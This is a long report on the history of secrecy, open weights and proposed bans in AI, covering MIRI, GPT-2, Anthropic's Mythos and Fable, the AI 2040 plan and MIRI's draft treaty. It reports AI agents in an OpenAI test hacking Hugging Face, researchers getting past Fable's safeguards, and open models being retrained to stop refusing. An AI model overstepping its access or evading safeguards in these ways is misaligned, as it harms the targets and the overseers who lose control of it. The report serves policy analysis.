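In November 2018 Nate Soares, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to help safety. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and Soares thought the answers might also help people build more powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without worrying at each step whether it was safe to share.

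Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed. It has since moved most of its effort to public communication and policy. The secrecy therefore probably kept little of value from careless developers. Outsiders never saw most of the work, so they can't be sure of this, and they couldn't correct the research or tell donors whether it was any good.

### The staged release of GPT-2

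OpenAI's first well-known attempt to withhold a model came in February 2019, with GPT-2. This language model had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it first published only a much smaller version. It released two larger versions, in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse, and the full model in November.

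By then OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and the outcome made the original fears look exaggerated. OpenAI could answer that it had not known in February whether misuse would follow, and that nine months was not long to wait to find out.

The delay also depended on nobody else building the same model. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a similar plan in June, partly because of hacker principles. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to publish because he wanted to support a norm of caution before models became more dangerous. Leahy then co-founded EleutherAI, which released open models, and within a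 few years he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights (the trained parameters). In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Since secrecy now protected OpenAI's revenue, outsiders had reason to doubt safety arguments for withholding information.

### The dispute over open weights

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse a request, close an account or fix a weakness for all users at once. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately and train it further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes two resulting problems: developers cannot recall a model after release, and users can bypass its safeguards. National borders do little to contain open-weight models. Hugging Face is banned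 in China, yet The Wire China (2026) reports that 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

People concerned about AI worry that a model can't be recalled once it is published. Eric Hughes wrote something similar about encryption in 1993, but he saw this as its appeal. An American ban on publishing models would also have to overcome the argument that publishing code is speech.

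The dispute became political in July 2026, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that signed a letter defending open models, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI.

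The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argued that closing a model does not by itself make it safe, since thieves can steal it and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology with a few providers. Reason magazine has made the same charge against the safety movement. The letter added that many independent teams can examine an open model, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* goes further and calls for truly open-source models, since weights alone do not give scientists everything they need.

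Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning legitimate American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals. But he doubted that wide access always favours defenders. An AI might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A model that failed could presumably not be published, so his proposal might still prevent some open releases, but only on evidence about the particular model.

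Both camps had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The two camps' arguments also address different dangers. Publishing weights spreads power and helps outsiders find faults, but nobody can withdraw a published model after finding a serious fault.

### The capability gap and the evidence of misuse

Keeping a model closed delays wider access only until an open one catches up. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber capabilities alone at six to seven months in October 2026. These figures are averages from benchmarks, and the small rise from three to four months is weak evidence of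 a trend. They suggest that a company withholding a dangerous cyber capability can expect to delay wider access by months rather than years.

Epoch AI also tested what an open model could do once those months had passed. When programmers repair a security flaw in open-source software, they often publish the repair before users receive the update, and an attacker can read it to work out the flaw. Epoch gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the published repairs for the Firefox browser. For six releases, the model produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. This was an experiment, but it shows how AI can turn a harmless practice of openness into an information hazard.

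Evidence of actual misuse is harder to interpret. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about thirty organisations. Closed weights did not prevent the campaign, but they let Anthropic detect it and close the accounts. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, its developer could not have monitored them. The small number of recorded attacks using open language models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Harm from image generators is better documented. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found that people making child sexual abuse images with AI preferred open models.

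Some safeguards can survive the publication of a model's weights. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, working with EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The same month, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and judged that it stayed below their threshold for high risk. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, had earlier recommended that policymakers take much the same approach by collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds, and changing the rules if the risks exceed them.

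### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in a video program, which automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

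Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. For flaws still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company had them in April. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

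This restriction was much more developed than OpenAI's in 2019, and it had a better factual basis because the flaws were real and the partners could repair them. But a private company chose who would get the strongest defensive tool, and many of the recipients were already among the largest technology firms. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over. In October it opened a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals it had verified.

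### The government's ban on Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting both models down for everyone to comply. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

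The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including one from the Kimi family, and found they could do the same. The company therefore thought the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a capability that was already widely available.

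The government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic said a new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it would also block harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to future models and to tell them about serious misuse. It wanted a law that let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, and it said this order had not met that standard.

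Washington had used export controls to keep software from foreigners, as it had with encryption, but this time the software disappeared within hours. PGP was on thousands of private computers, while Fable was on servers that one company controlled. That control also reduced customers' privacy, because Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for attempts to defeat the safeguards. Someone running an open model at home leaves no such record with the developer.

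In August the administration prepared a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the review would exempt American companies' open-weight models. This was odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release if the reviewers miss something. The framework was also secret. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, and described the result as a de facto licensing system.

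### Publishing the research and keeping the weights

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, proposed nearly the opposite arrangement in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) explains that after 2030 the two governments would stop big companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search private computers for old ones. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any firm with as much computing power could build something comparable.

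Under the version the project favours, companies would do their research in special data centres. Almost all their code, experiments and training records would be public, and outsiders could buy computing time there to run their own tests. Model weights and some training data would stay inside. To make theft harder, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of all of it. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about twelve days even if a thief had the whole connection, so the limit mainly gives guards time to notice the theft.

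Bostrom had worried in 2017 that open science would shrink the leader's advantage and leave no time for safety. Plan A favors a smaller advantage because it would limit the pace of AI development by treaty. If everyone must publish, a company also gains less by racing to a new technique, and outside critics can check its safety claims. The plan accepts a risk that MIRI tried to avoid in 2018. It gives a very rough guess that two-thirds of progress in AI methods would reach secret projects, compared with 14% under the strictest secrecy it considers. It accepts this because it treats badly informed regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects. Someone could also use the published methods to improve existing open-weight models.

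Supporters of openness noticed the change. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagreed with parts of the plan but praised it for not equating safety with locked-down information. A critic of the plan, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, also liked its openness and recalled that parts of the AI safety movement had argued for secrecy.

The return to openness is only partial because the plan makes research public without letting individuals own the strongest models. A cypherpunk could run PGP on a home computer, but someone who read all of a company's published research in 2035 would still need an enormous, inspected data centre to use it. Publication would mainly benefit other companies and countries. Alexander, who worked on the plan, says it forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least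 a quarter of the leader's computing power.

Alexander calls the ban on new open-weight models "a genuine cost to freedom", though perhaps a small one, since companies may not want to give away models that cost $10 billion to train. He is less confident than his colleagues that the exchange would work, because a less idealistic government could ban open weights without ever requiring anyone to publish the research.

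## The demand for an enforced global halt, 2023–2026

The AI Futures Project's plan depends on a treaty, and before 2023 few people in AI safety had publicly asked governments for one. In March of that year, two appeals appeared within days of each other, one for a six-month pause and the other, by Yudkowsky, for an indefinite worldwide halt, backed by air strikes if necessary.

### The pause letter and the *TIME* article

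The milder appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from disaster. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not ask for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market.

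The signers also argued that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The Extropians had wanted inventors to make such decisions for themselves, so the signers differed from them on politics as well as on the danger. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signers. None of these five had been prominent in the Extropian debates, so the letter is better evidence of new people joining the cause than of Extropians changing their minds.

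No major developer paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk. Musk later built large models at his company xAI, and has indicated that the race would happen without him.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that he had not signed the letter proposing it because the proposal did not go far enough. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He also repeated his 2006 argument that they would have to succeed on the first attempt.

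He therefore wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He wanted them to track every graphics chip sold and make no exceptions for their own militaries. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on biology, but said he would drop the idea if it complicated matters. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

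In 2002 Bostrom had defended using force against countries that rejected controls on nanotechnology, so the idea was not new in these circles. The practical situation had changed more. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected a ban to fail because a lone hacker would eventually have enough computing power at home. By 2023 the strongest models needed thousands of specialised chips in large, conspicuous buildings. His proposal to lower the cap on computing power over time suggests that he still took the risk of a lone hacker seriously, but governments could now count the chips.

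Some readers who shared his fear of AI were appalled. They thought bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and that people less certain of doom should not accept that risk. Defenders replied that any serious arms treaty relies on force if diplomacy and sanctions fail. They cited Israel's strikes on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. But Israel has nuclear weapons and Iraq and Syria did not, so these cases are weak evidence about the risk of attacking a nuclear power.

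### Why Yudkowsky turned to governments

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had seen little hope in politics. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment. In a comment on the announcement, he advised people who hoped for a political solution to start with a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this was a much easier problem than AI, and that they would either succeed and gain experience or fail and lose their optimism.

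MIRI explained the change in a strategy statement in January 2024. Its staff had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach a dangerous system with few new ideas. Politicians and the public were also more willing to listen than MIRI had assumed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority leader Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

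Yudkowsky similarly wrote in *TIME* that friends had told him people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology. He called this reaction saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry.

None of this required him or his colleagues to trust governments more. MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was not very optimistic about policy either, but "There is just nothing else left." In the comments on the strategy statement, one of MIRI's defenders said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they did not believe alignment would come too late. They supported intervention because they had concluded that their preferred methods had failed,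 not because they had come to like regulation.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If that proved impossible, MIRI wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the aim more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that the stop should last "for a very long time".

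Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed. She thought technical work was the institute's real strength and did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. A reader of the statement objected that perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was poor evidence that the problem was too hard.

An Extropian would have recognized the goals beyond the halt. MIRI said it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should first become more intelligent, for example by uploading their minds into computers, and that these enhanced people should then work on alignment. They wanted a powerful state mainly to keep everyone alive until then.

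### The book and the statement on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They argue that nobody can directly choose the goals that training gives an AI, or reliably read them from its parameters. A superintelligence whose goals leave out human survival might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

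*Book Review*, a sympathetic response, finds the book's thesis probably true and says this is enough to make building superintelligence very unwise. Kraus judged that the case for doom depends on unsettled questions. A reader could agree with Kraus and still want a halt, because the case for caution does not require the certainty expressed in the book's title.

The following month the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement now has 134,015 signatures according to the institute's website, about four times as many as the pause letter. It replaced the letter's fixed period with conditions for ending the ban, but did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed or how to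 enforce the ban.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI tried to fill this gap with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Their draft has fifteen articles and borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They call the numbers in it best guesses.

Article I forbids member countries from developing superintelligence or letting anyone else develop it on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which systems would qualify, the treaty would treat unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

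Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its members would initially be just the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, which either country could veto. In an emergency, its director-general could change some of the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

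Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, so a university in Ohio could need a Chinese official's permission to train a medium-sized model. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

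### Sixteen chips

To keep people from secretly breaking the limit on training, Article V gives countries 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared sites open to inspection. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud computing customers do now.

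The limits on chips and training are meant to work together, as this report's own calculation from the draft's figures shows. One H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so sixteen can do about 1.58 × 10^16. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy. At 50% use, the sixteen chips would take roughly two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP. A run a hundred times larger would take about four years.

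| Size of training run | What changes above this size | Time on 16 H100s at 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on retraining models older than the treaty | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4.0 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days for the smallest of these runs and two years for the largest, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast. By either estimate, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could break the rule on permission within weeks, but would need to run them continuously for years to break the main ban.

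Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. This looks practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. The treaty would go further by tracking each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and the Council could limit how many the world makes.

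Article VII covers what people do with the chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work owners had declared. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training needs the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, the site would have to switch its chips off.

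### Restrictions on research

Article VIII of the treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

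Under Article IX, governments would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. Many more people have some relevant knowledge. Top AI conferences draw around 70,000 people, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics.

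The precedents the drafters cite include the encryption export rules that the cypherpunks fought. Those rules had some effect even though determined people ignored them, but a few such people could undo this treaty by continuing to develop a method in secret.

The paper says that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technology. It calls for a ban on research in this case because limits on chips alone would still let AI improve through better methods.

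### Inspection and force

Article X relies mostly on national intelligence agencies, but also on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. The Council could also order up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country and require access within 24 hours. If a member accuses another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused five days to explain itself.

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, members would first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its equipment. They could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government, and they would have to say publicly what would make them stop. Other members would agree not to treat a proper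 strike as aggression.

This provision adds procedures to the airstrike proposed in Yudkowsky's article. The drafters explain that most treaties leave the threat of force unstated, but that stating it should deter countries better and make abuse harder. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these precedents have the same weakness as Israel's earlier strikes. If China violated the treaty, the United States would have to decide whether to bomb the only other founding member of the Council.

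A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but Article XV would require it to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment first. After it left, the other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The remaining articles provide for tests of new models and a review every three years. The drafters expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, until alignment research has a record of success over many years and the world can control who uses the results.

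### What the drafters admit it would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections might also expose secrets. Delay would be especially hard on transhumanists, many of whom hope advanced AI will defeat ageing. The exception for medical research makes the delay less harmful, but it would offer little to someone who thinks only a general superintelligence could cure ageing.

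The drafters also accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI chips and monitors researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might gain unrivalled power over everyone else. They argue that the treaty would prevent this, and that narrow legal powers and shared control would limit abuse.

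The comparison helps MIRI's case less than it seems to. It assumes that a company could make superintelligence obedient, which MIRI thinks very unlikely with present methods. Readers who share MIRI's pessimism would already support the treaty to avoid extinction. The point about tyranny has more force for readers who expect alignment to succeed, but they have less reason to want a halt lasting decades.

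The safeguards also depend heavily on two governments checking each other. This makes it hard for either to use the technical body against its rival, but it protects citizens of either country much less, as it does a third country that both want to restrain. Bryan Caplan had warned that an agency with a narrow purpose might not keep to it, and here the agency could redraw the boundaries of forbidden research as the science changed. The drafters allow this because fixed boundaries would soon be out of date.

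### Cheating, better algorithms and political will

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. By the same arithmetic as before, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would probably be no more dangerous than models companies had already released. Such a violation would therefore be survivable at first, but would become more serious as methods improved.

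The Council can order a surprise inspection only if all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies, but the treaty provides no neutral judge.

Better algorithms may be the harder problem. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of 10^24 today, and sixteen chips could complete it in two weeks. Progress can also be sudden: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. If this continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the drafters say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked.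 A completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and the drafters admit that the treaty might not catch it.

The longer governments wait, the more intrusive a treaty would have to be. The draft concentrates on training, on the view that the models of August 2025 were not clearly able to do much to create superintelligence themselves. Once models can do a substantial share of AI research, inspectors would also need to control how people use existing models. Newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview are far more capable, so the treaty might need such controls from the start.

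The drafters say that no government has the will to adopt their plan. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should change this, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. But a regulator can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from experience with similar equipment, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Experts' guesses differ widely, and leaders who expect a rival to cheat may accept the risk of racing rather than come second. The drafters estimate that an American halt without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by only the two countries might gain a couple of years.

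They propose starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and exchange information, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Other safety advocates prefer a shorter slowdown or a different arrangement.

### How near governments are

AI was a major subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned that week that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face that summer. The same day, a group of countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre counts 22 countries, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counts 21 and notes that the United States and China were not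 among them. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports that the group wanted to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it and promoted superintelligence instead (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better incident reporting.

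In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before another "warning shot". Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. A country can pass such laws without a treaty, but its ban would not stop developers elsewhere.

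In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence has not become law.

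These steps resemble the early, voluntary stages of MIRI's plan, but they don't include the two countries that were supposed to begin it. On November 23 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so it will be up to his successor to hold countries to the deadline.

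## The argument that AI is an exception to libertarian rules

The MIRI researchers who drafted the 2025 treaty wrote that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technology. Some well-known supporters of strict rules for the most capable AI models go further and want much less regulation of housing, medicine, shipping or nuclear power. This combination of views can be called AI exceptionalism.

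### What its supporters say about other fields

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built. The 80,000 Hours interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* covers that campaign, housing policy and the dangers of AI.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, called the standard objections to regulation "usually highly accurate". He expected a new AI regulator to stifle innovation, but thought "that could be exactly what we need" to prevent extinction. He still disliked the pause letter's demand that developers be confident a system's effects would be positive. It reminded him of the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he thought it came close to a ban. He would have required only certainty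 that people could contain the system and that it posed no existential risk. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), he conceded that the Cato Institute's arguments against regulation are mostly correct in most contexts, but complained that Cato applied them to AI without specifying which rules would cause which harms.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander wrote that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", because it usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. He blamed the FDA's slow approvals for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and San Francisco's housing rules for homes that cost millions. But American medicines are mostly safe, and he credited the nuclear regulator with preventing any major accident since 1975 by blocking new plants. He concluded that people who fear AI will destroy the world should perhaps accept "a San-Francisco-housing-level of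 impediment and frustration".

His nuclear example is overstated. Dozens of reactors already on order opened after 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, so even a very cautious regulator can miss something.

Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", people who mix liberal and libertarian views and grew up on Robert Heinlein's science fiction. He still thinks all law rests on violence, but he values the kind of violence that people can predict and avoid. He briefly cites bans on new housing, which raise rents, as an example of unjust law.

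Yudkowsky thinks regulation should generally depend on whom a product endangers. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks countries need a treaty. He also writes that some politicians have proved "a lot more sensible" than libertarian literature had led him to expect.

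The economist Samuel Hammond similarly argues in *Ninety five theses on AI* that someone can be an "accelerationist" about housing, transport and healthcare and still worry about future AI. Other safety advocates see no need for an exception. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that there was "nothing like the FDA" for AI. He treats the agency as a model, unlike Alexander, who considers it a failure that happens to have a desirable side effect.

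### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but their reasons fit together roughly as follows:

1. Markets and courts usually correct mistakes after some harm has occurred, and this works better than making everyone ask permission in advance.
2. Correction requires survivors, and an AI disaster might leave none.
3. The dead would include people who never agreed to the risk.
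4. Strict rules would reduce the danger by enough to justify the benefits they delay.
5. Governments can enforce such rules on a few AI companies and chip makers without policing everyone else.

A libertarian can readily accept the premise about markets and the principle behind the premise about consent. Harm to people outside a deal, which economists call an externality, is the standard libertarian reason for having laws at all. Even Max More accepted a limit of this kind in 1991. Mowshowitz defends AI rules on "a standard externality and public goods theory basis", with higher stakes.

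Lack of consent is not enough to justify a ban, however. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk without asking them. Most libertarians allow driving because the risk is small and an injured pedestrian can sue. The case for treating AI differently therefore depends on the claim that AI could kill nearly everyone, and people can reject that claim without giving up any libertarian principle.

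The premise about enforcement is also a claim about AI, and it holds only temporarily because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Even now, the comparison with nuclear materials is imperfect. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can control it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many harmless uses, and an inspector may have to look at what a customer is computing to tell whether it is harmless.

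These premises could also justify strict rules for some biological research, such as experiments that make viruses more contagious. That helps the argument, because a principle that applied only to AI would look like special pleading.

### The price of a year's delay

Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, if it went well. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the number that extinction would cause. For the delay to save as many people alive today as it lost, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

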